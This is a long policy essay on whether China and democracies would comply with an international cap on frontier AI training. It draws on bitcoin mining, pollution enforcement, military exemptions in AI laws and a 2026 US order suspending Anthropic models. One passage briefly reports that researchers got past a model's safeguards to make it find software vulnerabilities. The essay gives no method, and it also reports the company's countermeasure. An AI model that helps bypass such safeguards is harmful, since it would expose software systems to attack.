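| April 2021, just before the crackdown | about 46% |
| July and August 2021 | close to zero |
| September 2021 | 22.29% |
| January 2022 | 21.11% |

The ban did not cause the whole decline in China's share of bitcoin mining. The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded* reported that the share was already shrinking in the year before the crackdown. Measured from April 2021, the ban and everything else that happened in those months cut the share by somewhat more than half.

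The figures for July to September are also suspect. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) explains that the data come from mining pools, groups of miners who share their earnings, which locate their members by internet address. Miners can disguise their location by routing their traffic through another country. The data put 3.06% of world mining in Germany and 1.97% in Ireland, although the Cambridge researchers knew of no significant mining in either. China's share rose from nothing to 22% in a month, which is too fast for miners to have found or built enough hidden sites. The researchers think it more likely that many Chinese miners never stopped, but hid their location while the crackdown was at its height and then became less careful.

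The total computing power of the bitcoin network can be estimated from the public record of transactions without knowing where miners are, so a miner in Sichuan who pretends to be in Germany is still counted. This total fell to 57 exahashes per second (an exahash is a billion billion guesses) on 27 June 2021, less than a third of its level before the ban. Estimates for a single day are noisy, but a fall this large means that many Chinese machines really were switched off. By late December the total had almost fully recovered, as miners moved their machines abroad and others expanded.

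Beijing shut down much of China's Bitcoin mining within weeks, but a substantial part of it survived or came back. Underground miners used small, scattered sites and off-grid electricity. China's share of the network's computing power stayed about the same between September 2021 and January 2022 while the network grew, so Chinese mining grew by about 30% under a complete ban. Four years after the ban, Bitcoin News reported an estimate by the mining company Luxor that put China third in the world, with 14.06%. Luxor and Cambridge use different methods, so their figures can't be combined to show a trend. But Luxor's estimate for China, 145 exahashes per second, is more than the entire network had in September 2021.

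The first few months of an AI pause would be easier to enforce than the later ones. If foreign governments had judged China's cryptocurrency mining ban by the reported figures for July and August 2021, they would have concluded that compliance was almost perfect.

### What the companies won in 2026

Large companies have less need to hide than bitcoin miners, because they can try to change the rules. In ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding complains that foreign observers can hardly imagine Chinese firms resisting their government. He recalls that Alibaba and Tencent refused to hand over customers' loan data to a national credit scoring scheme. (That resistance had its limits. In September 2021, during the crackdown on technology companies, Alibaba's affiliate Ant began to share consumer credit data with the central bank.)

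The latest dispute was over draft rules for AI companions, which the CAC published on 27 December 2025. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* described a heated discussion among Chinese AI specialists. Much of the concern was about training data. An existing standard lets companies train their models on users' conversations by default, as long as users can reach the opt-out setting in four clicks or fewer. The draft would have required each user's separate consent. Chen He, a data compliance manager at a Chinese securities firm whose commentary Ding translated, predicted that AI companies would object collectively. Chen suggested that few users would agree if the app asked them directly.

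The CAC and four other bodies issued the final rules in April 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's guide, makes it possible to compare the two versions:

| Issue | Draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Training on users' conversations | Separate consent for all of it | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
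| Services covered | Unclear; possibly almost all chatbots | Only continuing emotional interaction; work assistants, question answering, education and research excluded |
| "Socialist core values" in training data | Required | Still required |
| Users at which a safety assessment is due | 1 million registered or 100,000 active a month | The same |

According to the Carnegie Endowment, it was very unclear which services the draft covered, and the final wording excluded most ordinary uses of a chatbot. The draft's user thresholds, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) had described, did not change. Ding had expected the requirement on socialist values to weaken because officials would find it so hard to check, but it stayed.

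It is unclear whether lobbying produced these changes. The regulators may have listened to academics or reconsidered for their own reasons. But the change on conversations resembles one in 2023, when the final rules on generative AI relaxed the demands on training data. Those rules also dropped strict deadlines for retraining models that broke them, as the law firm Slaughter and May noted. In both cases the regulators loosened the limits on what goes into a model but kept much of their control over what reaches the public. A cap on training would be the kind of restriction they have been most willing to compromise on.

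Once the rules were final, the companies obeyed. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, before the rules took effect on 15 July, ByteDance and Alibaba were removing companions that users had created in their apps. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) also lists Tencent's Yuanbao among the services that suspended such features. The largest fine under the rules is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is trivial for companies of this size. The companies were presumably thinking of the regulators' power to suspend a service, and perhaps of what had happened to Didi.

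### A dozen developers instead of thousands of factories

One objection is that frontier AI is far easier to police than air pollution or bitcoin. The central inspectors punished some 29,000 companies, whereas a cap of 10^26 FLOP would affect perhaps a dozen. Beijing could send a permanent team to each of them without involving the provinces.

Training a frontier model is also harder to hide than mining Bitcoin. Bitcoin machines work independently, so a miner who splits a large site into a hundred small ones loses little. Frontier training needs a great many chips that constantly exchange results. A hundred H100 chips hidden in a warehouse would take about 79 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The 50,000 or so needed to finish in two months would draw far too much power for the local grid company to overlook.

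*Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) found that large power plants met tighter limits earlier than small ones. However, the plants' own reports agreed only weakly with satellite data in the regions where the new limits were toughest. A large site is hard to hide, but its owner can still misreport what goes on inside. Inspectors would easily find a data centre with 50,000 chips, but they would need the company's records or equipment of their own to establish whether the chips were training a new model or answering questions from customers of an old one.

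Having few developers also makes each failure more serious. A pollution limit still makes the air cleaner if one factory in ten ignores it, but a pause on AI development fails if one developer in ten does. If each of twelve developers independently has a 95% chance of obeying for as long as the treaty lasts, the chance that all twelve obey is 0.95^12, or about 54%. At 99% each, it rises to about 89%. Beijing would need to enforce the pause more reliably than it has enforced rules in most other fields, though it would have far fewer companies to watch.

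The reply seems right about a pause that the leadership cares about and keeps monitoring. A dozen companies with conspicuous data centres could not defy Xi for long, and the companion rules suggest that they would not try. The reply is weaker for a treaty that has become a lower priority for the leadership after two or three years, when a province wants its data centre to earn money and the developer's rivals appear to be getting ahead. It also weakens as developers learn to do more with less compute, because the cap would have to fall to stay effective, and each reduction would cover more companies, including smaller ones.

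A foreign government would have trouble telling whether Beijing was behind a breach. If American intelligence found an illegal training run in an inland province, Xi might have ordered it, tolerated it, or never heard of it. The record on pollution and bitcoin makes the last two explanations plausible, though the selective enforcement argument depends on the first. If the other governments in a treaty treated every violation as a deliberate betrayal by Beijing, the treaty could collapse over a company's fraud.

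### Remedies that do not need an independent regulator

The participant who red-teamed *A Narrow Path* concluded that China would not create an independent AI regulator and that a treaty should not depend on one. Instead, the treaty should call for competence, transparency and oversight, with the central government responsible for enforcement. An international body could supply local regulators with equipment, training and standard procedures, which would also be a tactful way to monitor them. The participant also suggested using the Party committees inside AI companies, but was less sure about this because closer Party control brings its own risks.

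Beijing might welcome some of this help for its own reasons. The central government automated the air monitors because it could not trust its own cities' figures, and it would have the same difficulty with AI developers and the provinces that sponsor them. The pollution record also suggests how to design the monitoring. Instruments worked better than promises, and satellite data exposed collusion because mayors could not use contracts to influence the readings. Beijing never barred its six monitoring companies from doing other business with the cities they monitored. Fisman and colleagues suspect that a ban would have discouraged companies from bidding. A treaty body could pay its monitors enough to accept such a ban.

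The participant takes China's civil nuclear industry, by most accounts a success, as a model. Its regulator, the National Nuclear Safety Administration, is part of a Party-led ministry and works alongside inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Beijing even partly paused the industry after the Fukushima accident in March 2011, approving no new reactors for about a year and a half, although most of those under construction went ahead. But everyone in the nuclear industry could see how much an accident would hurt them, while an AI developer that breaks a cap may expect only to get a better model. And because China is a recognised nuclear-weapon state, it chooses which of its civil facilities to offer for IAEA inspection, and its military ones are excluded.

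## State and military AI outside the rules

China's AI rules, like its nuclear inspections, mostly exclude the armed forces. This is weak evidence of what Beijing would do under a treaty, because most of these rules also exclude private research, and the clearest military exemption is in a law about data.

### What the scope clauses leave out

Article 2 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) exempts companies, universities and research institutes, among others, that "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public". The list doesn't mention the army, the police or the intelligence services, but a model with no public users, such as one that sorts satellite photographs for a missile brigade, falls outside the rules anyway.

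The other articles are limited in the same way. Article 17 requires a security assessment only from services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Article 19 lets inspectors ask about training data and algorithms, but they can ask only service providers. Article 16 names the ministries that supervise generative AI, including the police ministry but not the Central Military Commission or the Ministry of State Security. Under these measures, a laboratory that worked only for the army would not have to file anything with the CAC or answer its questions.

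The 2026 rules on AI companions also apply to services offered to the public (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). Geopolitechs noted that the draft excluded companies' in-house use and products for overseas users.

A Chinese regulation of April 2026 does cover AI research. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* describes the measures, in which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other agencies require ethics reviews of AI projects. The draft covered "AI scientific research and technology development" that may pose ethical risks, according to *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Under the final version, a committee normally decides on a project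 within 30 days, reviews it again at least once a year and can suspend or end it. Projects on a government list also need a second review by outside experts. This is the closest Chinese law comes to requiring permission before AI research begins, though the committee usually belongs to the institution that wants to do the research.

The ethics measures make universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies responsible, and do not mention the armed forces. State-owned arms manufacturers are companies, so the measures formally cover them. But when a project needs the second review, the largest state-owned companies submit it directly to the ministry in charge of them, and a ministry with suitable ethics rules of its own may apply those instead. The seven universities closest to the defence industry come under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also leads on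 AI ethics.

| Rule | Covers | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Services offered to the mainland public | Research, internal use, models built only for state customers |
| AI companion rules, 2026 | Public services with continuing emotional interaction | Work assistants, customer service, education |
| AI ethics measures, 2026 | Research and development that may pose ethical risks | No mention of the armed forces; ministries may apply their own rules |
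| Data Security Law, 2021 | Data handling in mainland China, including by civilian state bodies | Military data; separate law for state secrets |

China's Data Security Law is the best evidence of special treatment for the military. The law requires civilian government bodies to protect the data they hold and provides for sanctions against officials who fail to do so, according to *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, a translation by Stanford University's DigiChina project. Article 53 refers state secrets to a separate law, and Article 54 leaves the protection of military data to the Central Military Commission. In the Chinese original, the commission makes its rules "on the basis of" the law, a phrase the translation omits, but the commission still writes the rules for its own forces.

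The AI regulations are weak evidence that Beijing would exempt its own projects from a treaty. The 2023 measures exempt DeepSeek's researchers from CAC oversight just as they exempt the army's, because the regulators were concerned with what the public would read. The Data Security Law is better evidence, since it covers civilian ministries but exempts the army, though democracies write similar exemptions. China has also accepted treaty limits that bind its army. It ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and declared former production sites to the inspectors, though the US State Department says it cannot certify that China has met all its obligations. The domestic exemptions are therefore a poor guide to what Beijing would sign, and signing would not guarantee that the army complied.

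### What the armed forces buy

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes many of its contracts. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 notices with a stated value total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. They then looked more closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts.

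| Type of supplier | Disclosed value | Average contract | Top supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | $242.9 million | $747,340 | China Electronics Technology Group (90 contracts) |
| Universities and research institutes | $43.4 million | $161,438 | Chinese Academy of Sciences (92) |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | $100.8 million | $170,048 | iFlytek Digital (20) |

Of the 338 suppliers, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but the state-owned companies won the expensive ones. An institute of China Electronics Technology Group received $5.1 million for a system to combine and use large amounts of data. Northwestern Polytechnical University received almost $700,000 to design and verify an algorithm. iFlytek Digital, which iFlytek's executives still owned after iFlytek sold its shares, won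 contracts for speech translation and decision support. iFlytek itself helped build the surveillance programmes in Xinjiang and Tibet.

CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* found that most of the Chinese army's requests for bids had relatively small budgets and short timelines, often three to six months. Some were for systems that recognise people by their faces or the way they walk, tools that recover deleted data, and technology for making and detecting deepfakes. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* lists unmanned combat vehicles, cyber defence and ship tracking among the uses the army is testing.

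A supplier with six months and $250,000 can adapt an existing model but cannot train a frontier one. The army often starts from models that private developers have published. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, looked at hundreds of tenders involving DeepSeek and found that private contractors had won most of the work of integrating DeepSeek's models into other systems. DeepSeek itself may not have been involved, since anyone can download the weights.

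The published contracts don't rule out a secret frontier project, because such a project would presumably be classified and McFaul and colleagues had no access to classified contracts. Their data describe the army's ordinary AI work, most of which would be legal under a pause. Training a drone to recognise ships or a camera to recognise a person's walk takes far less compute than any cap under discussion. The army and the security services could carry on with such systems openly, so the plentiful evidence that the PLA is busy with AI is little help in predicting whether it would break a limit on frontier models.

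### State laboratories and state shareholders

The Chinese state has laboratories that train large models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2018 with government support, released Wu Dao 2.0 in 2021. The model had 1.75 trillion parameters, more than any other model announced by then. Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and Shanghai AI Laboratory, both government-backed, have also trained large language models. In 2024 China Telecom, a state-owned operator with many data centres, announced a trillion-parameter model trained on Chinese chips.

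But private developers have overtaken them. The four models that the Chinese press identified as meeting the thresholds in October's draft export rules all came from private developers, namely Moonshot, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek. Two people from the Wu Dao project also started private companies: Tang Jie, who led the project, co-founded Z.ai, and Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot. A government that wanted its own frontier project would have to attract such people back or take over the companies where they now work.

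The state has also been buying into AI companies. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese governments at all levels set up an average of 238 venture capital funds a year between 2013 and 2018, and the 2017 national AI plan redirected this system towards AI. In 2025 Z.ai accepted investment from state funds in several cities. The United States had put the company on a trade blacklist that January for allegedly helping to modernise the Chinese military, a claim the company disputed.

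DeepSeek took no outside money until 2026. In May, Fortune (2026) named a state fund that finances chipmakers, known as the Big Fund, as the lead investor in a round of up to $7.35 billion. TrendForce's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion* (2026) gave a different account, in which Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, contributed 20 billion yuan and Tencent 10 billion. Another state body, the National AI Industry Investment Fund, put in 1 billion, or about 2% of the total. It invested directly, kept its vote and can sell when it likes, whereas every other outside investor had to accept a five-year lock-up and no voting rights. These details come from unnamed sources who spoke to the technology publication The Information, and Reuters could not immediately verify them, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal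 structure*.

If the reported terms are accurate, Liang still controls DeepSeek, and the company is still a private developer by ordinary definitions. A small voting stake would not let the state direct its research, but it would give the state a formal position that no other outside investor has. DeepSeek's employees have reportedly already handed in their passports.

### What would happen if the private developers stopped

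A state project that uses DeepSeek's models would be set back if DeepSeek stopped improving them. People who make the selective enforcement argument rarely discuss this, and describe the state as continuing to advance as if it had never depended on companies. How much the state would lose depends on what happens to the companies' chips and staff.

Suppose first that the halt is real. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot stop training more capable models, and their chips go on answering customers' questions with the old ones. State laboratories keep every model published before the halt. They can adapt these to military uses, connect them to weapons and databases, and get more out of them by letting them compute for longer on each question. But no better Chinese models arrive. If American companies have stopped as well, there are no better American models to learn from either. (Developers can train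 a model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation.)

To move ahead, the state would have to train its own models, and the compute required is a serious obstacle. A training run ten times a cap of 10^26 FLOP would take a laboratory about eight years with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or nine to ten months with 100,000. Better algorithms would reduce these times, perhaps by a lot. There are no reliable public figures on how China's AI chips are split between state bodies and private companies, so it is hard to say how many a state laboratory could get without taking them from the companies.

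The halt could be only nominal. DeepSeek could announce that it had stopped while its best researchers moved to a government institute or stayed at their desks under a secret contract. The chips might not even leave the building. Chinese law would make this easy to order, though an informal request from the relevant officials would probably be enough. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work, and the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian resources once it has declared a mobilisation.

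Suppose American models are a year ahead when both countries stop, measured at China's previous rate of improvement. A Chinese state project moving at a fifth of that rate would need five years to catch up with the frozen American models. One that had absorbed the companies and kept up the old rate would need one year. These numbers are only illustrative, and the slower project could accelerate if its models became good at AI research. Still, a treaty partner would have a much better chance of noticing the project in five years than in one.

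The faster project would also be harder to keep secret. It would involve most of the country's leading AI researchers, data centres that foreigners already know about, and companies with outside shareholders. Tencent, for example, would ask what had happened to the 10 billion yuan it invested, and Z.ai's shares trade in Hong Kong. Far fewer people would know about a small state laboratory, but it would also have far fewer chips. Beijing could give up some speed for more secrecy, but it would struggle to get both.

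In the nominal halt, Beijing has only renamed its companies' work, without restraining it. A treaty that bound only private developers would permit this, but a limit on training runs that applied to everyone would forbid it.

### ChinaTalk's three scenarios

There has been no AI treaty to test any of this. The closest test is how Beijing will respond when a Chinese company builds a model that the security services would like to keep for themselves. *China's Mythos Moment*, a July 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, set out three possible responses. Mythos is an Anthropic model that can find software flaws at scale. Anthropic first gave it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. In June, Tang Jie had predicted that China would have an equivalent before the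 end of the year.

The scenarios follow an imaginary Z.ai model called GLM 6:

1. **Open release.** Z.ai publishes the weights as usual, and outsiders discover within days that the model finds unknown flaws in software. Criminals can use it, but it also makes Z.ai one of China's most valuable companies. Beijing tolerates the release and then brings in stricter licensing for later models, including checks on their hacking abilities.
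2. **Staged release.** Ministries and large state companies such as the electricity grid operator get the model first and repair their own systems. The Ministry of State Security looks for flaws to exploit abroad. Officials keep postponing a wider release because nobody wants the blame if it goes wrong. Eventually the public gets a weakened open version, and Z.ai sells access to the stronger one.
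3. **State monopoly.** The CAC requires companies to report major updates and to give the government exclusive access. The army and the Ministry of State Security test the model and keep the full version. Z.ai releases a weakened one and goes on looking like a normal company, while its rivals sign over computing power to it and the staff on its government projects surrender their passports.

Four members of staff gave their own probabilities:

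| | Open release | Staged release | State monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Average | 32.5% | 45% | 22.5% |

Jordan thinks Xi learned from the technology crackdown that he can't rely on the state for frontier breakthroughs. He still doubts the best models will stay open, because the benefits of openness, such as goodwill abroad, are shared among many, while the harm falls on a security apparatus that doesn't want dissidents to have the same hacking tools as the police. Developers also need something to sell. Aqib gives open release a better chance because Moonshot had just published Kimi K3, a powerful model, apparently without close official scrutiny. Lily doubts the Party would expect state involvement to improve on what private companies have achieved. She also points out that everyone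 with the expertise to brief the leadership has an interest in the AI race.

These guesses come from four colleagues who had been arguing with one another, so their average deserves little weight. Three of the four thought a state monopoly was the least likely outcome. But staged release also gives the state the model before the public, and the combined probability of the two outcomes averages 67.5%. On these guesses, Beijing is more likely than not to give its own institutions privileged use of a dangerous model. This suggests those institutions would also ask to be exempt from a treaty, though exemption goes well beyond privileged use.

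Chinese officials have sent mixed signals. In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that officials meeting the AI companies also discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, and that models like Mythos had increased the officials' concern. The export rules that ministries drafted in October were much looser.

The state monopoly scenario fits the selective enforcement argument best. In it, the state partly absorbs a private developer, rather than building its own laboratory, and leaves the public side of the business running. Under a treaty, the public side could stop improving and the company would appear to be complying, as in a nominal halt.

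### Secret cities and well-known researchers

Irene, the only staff member who thinks a state monopoly is most likely, bases part of her case on history. Under a programme called "Two Bombs, One Satellite", China tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and launched its first satellite in 1970. The early work was highly classified, and some researchers could not talk about it until decades later. Wang Ganchang, an internationally known physicist, worked on the bomb for 17 years under a false name. Under the Third Front, which Mao began in 1964, China moved defence industries into the remote interior, out of reach of an American or Soviet attack, and built secret cities for them. Near Chongqing, soldiers spent about 17 years hollowing out a mountain for a plutonium plant that never opened. The government declassified it in 2002.

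Irene argues that a frontier model would in some ways be easier to hide than mines and factories. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but the images don't show which chips are inside or how heavily they are used. During a national AI boom, a secret project could be hidden among hundreds of ordinary ones.

American experience with China's first nuclear bomb partly supports her. In August 1964 US intelligence analysts correctly identified a test site at Lop Nur in Xinjiang, but thought China would not have enough nuclear material for a test before the end of the year. By late September the US government was publicly warning that a test might be close, and China carried one out on 16 October. The analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but it used enriched uranium. Analysts could make roughly the same mistake about a data centre, finding the site but misjudging what was going into it.

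The main argument against secrecy, which Irene also makes, is that a secret project would have to recruit from China's few star AI researchers. They know each other, and many have worked or studied overseas. Security officials would probably be wary of letting some of them in, but have no obvious replacements. This is why, in her scenario, the authorities partly absorb Z.ai instead of starting from nothing.

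I think this argument is stronger than the historical one.

China's nuclear programme is a weaker precedent for secret AI work than it seems. In the 1960s the state employed every physicist it needed, and few foreigners were in touch with them. China's leading AI researchers now work for private companies, publish under their own names and have former colleagues in California. The nuclear programme shows that Beijing could keep a large project partly hidden for years, but it is not an example of cheating on an agreement, because China had denounced the 1963 test ban treaty and refused to sign it.

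### Where the company already belongs to the state

In the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Russia, there is little separation between private AI developers and the state. The Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the UAE's Falcon models, is part of Abu Dhabi's government. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser, chairs G42, the country's main AI company. In Saudi Arabia, the sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, which launched in 2025 and took over an Arabic language model that a government authority had developed. The Russian state owns just over half of Sberbank, the bank behind the GigaChat models. Sberbank's main rival, Yandex, is private, but the Kremlin has had a say in its governance for years, and Russian investors bought the business from its Dutch parent in 2024.

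A ruler in the UAE or Saudi Arabia could not easily stop the companies and exempt the state, because stopping G42 or Humain would stop the state's own project. He could not plausibly blame a breach on a disobedient company either, as Beijing might. But the official who enforced the limit could also chair the company that wanted to exceed it.

Outsiders have more influence over the Gulf states than over China, because Gulf data centres depend on American chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two Gulf companies, G42 and Humain, subject to security and reporting conditions. Russia has no such access. Sanctions force its developers to get advanced chips through intermediaries, and their models are well behind China's.

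## Whether democracies would keep their side better

The selective enforcement argument also depends on democracies behaving better than China. Dodge and Hochberg base this claim on the rule of law. But a democratic government might be less willing than China's to exempt its own military and intelligence projects, or it might only be less able to keep exempted projects secret. The evidence is much better for the second difference.

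### People who could refuse or talk

Suppose an American president signed a treaty capping AI training and then wanted a covert project that broke it. Congress would have to fund the project, and at least a few members would have to know what the money was for. Government lawyers would have to find a reading of the treaty that allowed the project, and a company or national laboratory would have to supply chips and staff. Some of these people would owe the president nothing, and members of the opposition party would gain by exposing him.

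China has few equivalents. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, the human rights researcher Wang (2026) writes that Chinese experts may offer advice and citizens may complain online, but they do not form "independent centers of pressure". Since 2012 the government has crushed independent organisations and imprisoned human rights lawyers. When Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, warned that a planned national online identity system would extend state control, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. Wang also cites a survey in which 69% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks. She warns against taking the Chinese figure at face value, because the state censors what people read about AI.

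Wang writes about public debate, but it seems reasonable to extend her argument to secret laboratories. An engineer in Hangzhou who discovered an illegal training run could not take the story to an independent newspaper or an opposition politician in China. He could tell a foreigner, but at great personal risk.

Some American rules also require companies to disclose what they do in private. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of the models, normally every three months. China's 2023 measures do not cover internal use. But California keeps the summaries confidential, and SB 53 does not limit training.

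Litigation can reveal far more. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, including versions built for national security work. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's head, threatened to blacklist the company or compel its services under the Defense Production Act. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these events and quotes private emails between Anthropic's chief executive and a Pentagon under secretary. The judge ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against a critic. WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures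 against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* mentions a narrower case that was still before an appeals court in Washington.

Nothing comparable has become public about any Chinese developer's dealings with China's army. But Anthropic would have struggled to detect a breach. According to the court, the company cannot directly see how the U.S. military uses Claude and can enforce its restrictions only by contract.

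### What Western AI laws exempt

Western governments have been at least as careful as China to exempt their armed forces from AI rules. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity" involved. A private contractor that builds a targeting system for the French army is therefore exempt, just as the army is. The European Commission also lists an exemption for research, development and prototyping before release, which resembles the gap in China's 2023 measures.

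European judges may narrow the military exemption. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) explains that in 2020 the EU's Court of Justice limited an earlier national security exception to what governments do without private companies. Member states responded by trying to extend such exceptions to companies, and in the AI Act they succeeded. The court could still overrule them, because its case law on the EU treaties outranks the Act. Like China, the member states wanted a wide exemption, but unlike China, they have a court that can refuse them one.

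The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a closer precedent for a pause, because it is a binding treaty negotiated mostly by democracies. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed it on the first day, in September 2024. It states that "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention" (Council of Europe, 2024). Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although these activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a blanket exemption that covers any type of entity. The convention does bind civilian government, and more firmly than business, because parties must apply it to public authorities but can each choose how to deal with private companies.

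SB 53 has an exemption too, since its definition of catastrophic risk excludes any "Lawful activity of the federal government". It also lets developers redact their published reports to protect national security. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for large developers. No state could restrain the Pentagon in any case, because the US Constitution does not let states regulate the federal government.

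None of this proves that a government would cheat on a treaty, and neither do the Chinese scope clauses. But anyone who counts China's exemptions as a sign of bad faith has to count Europe's too. The Pentagon would probably resist a cap on its own models as hard as the People's Liberation Army would. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every AI services contract allow "any lawful use", so that no supplier could set narrower limits.

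### The Commerce Department's letter

In June 2026 the US government restrained a leading AI company about as fast as Beijing ever has, and without a new law.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | An executive order sets up a voluntary process for showing new models to the government before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
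| 12 June | Anthropic receives a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. and disables both models for everyone |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the letter |
| 23 June | A customer sues the government |
| 26 June | A second letter lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The government lifts its controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |

The first letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even an Anthropic employee in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off Americans too. It announced the shutdown the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping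 US Order* (2026).

The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argued that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and promised the government earlier access to future models.

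Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this use of such a letter as unprecedented. In three advisory opinions since 2009, the department had said that using software over the internet is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would have granted the power that the letter relied on. At a House hearing in July, reported by S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls confirmed that there had been no interagency review, and members of both parties questioned how his agency worked.

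This weakens the view that only an authoritarian government can halt an AI company by order. Like China's rules, though, the letter restricted who could use a model and left Anthropic free to train the next one. It also lasted only 18 days, and an order with such a doubtful legal basis might not survive in court for as long as a cap on training would have to last. The customer's suit, described in The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), came 11 days after the letter.

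The models' return resembled the staged release that ChinaTalk imagined for China. In both cases, the government wanted a say in who got a dangerous model first. Mythos 5 went first to American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

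The clearest contrast with China is how much the public learned. The US government did not publish its order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted, but Anthropic announced it within hours and a news organisation had the text within four days. Rep. Liccardo's letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), demanded answers within the first week. When officials in Zhejiang restricted DeepSeek's staff, outsiders had to rely on anonymous reports. But the American case was easy to expose because millions of customers had lost a product. A classified order to a laboratory would be harder to expose because it would inconvenience nobody outside the laboratory.

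### How long democratic secrets last

The United States has kept very large projects secret. More than 100,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. Soviet spies had known about the project for years, so it was hidden better from American voters than from the Soviet government.

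Later secrets came out, but slowly:

- In 1970 President Nixon ordered the destruction of the country's stocks of toxins. A CIA scientist kept about 11 grams of shellfish poison, and a Senate inquiry made this public in 1975.
- From 1997 the CIA built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet to study the threat. Officials disagreed over whether this broke the treaty banning biological weapons. The New York Times revealed the project in September 2001.
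- In October 2001 President Bush authorised wiretaps without warrants. The same newspaper published the story in December 2005, after holding it for about a year at the White House's request.

These secrets lasted between four and five years. Exposure in that time would be soon enough to catch an AI project that needed five years to catch up with a frozen rival, but far too late for one that needed a year. We also can't tell from three famous leaks how many secrets never leaked. But the leaks show that a democracy's own institutions sometimes expose its secrets without foreign inspectors, and the toxin case shows that an American agency, too, can disobey the president.

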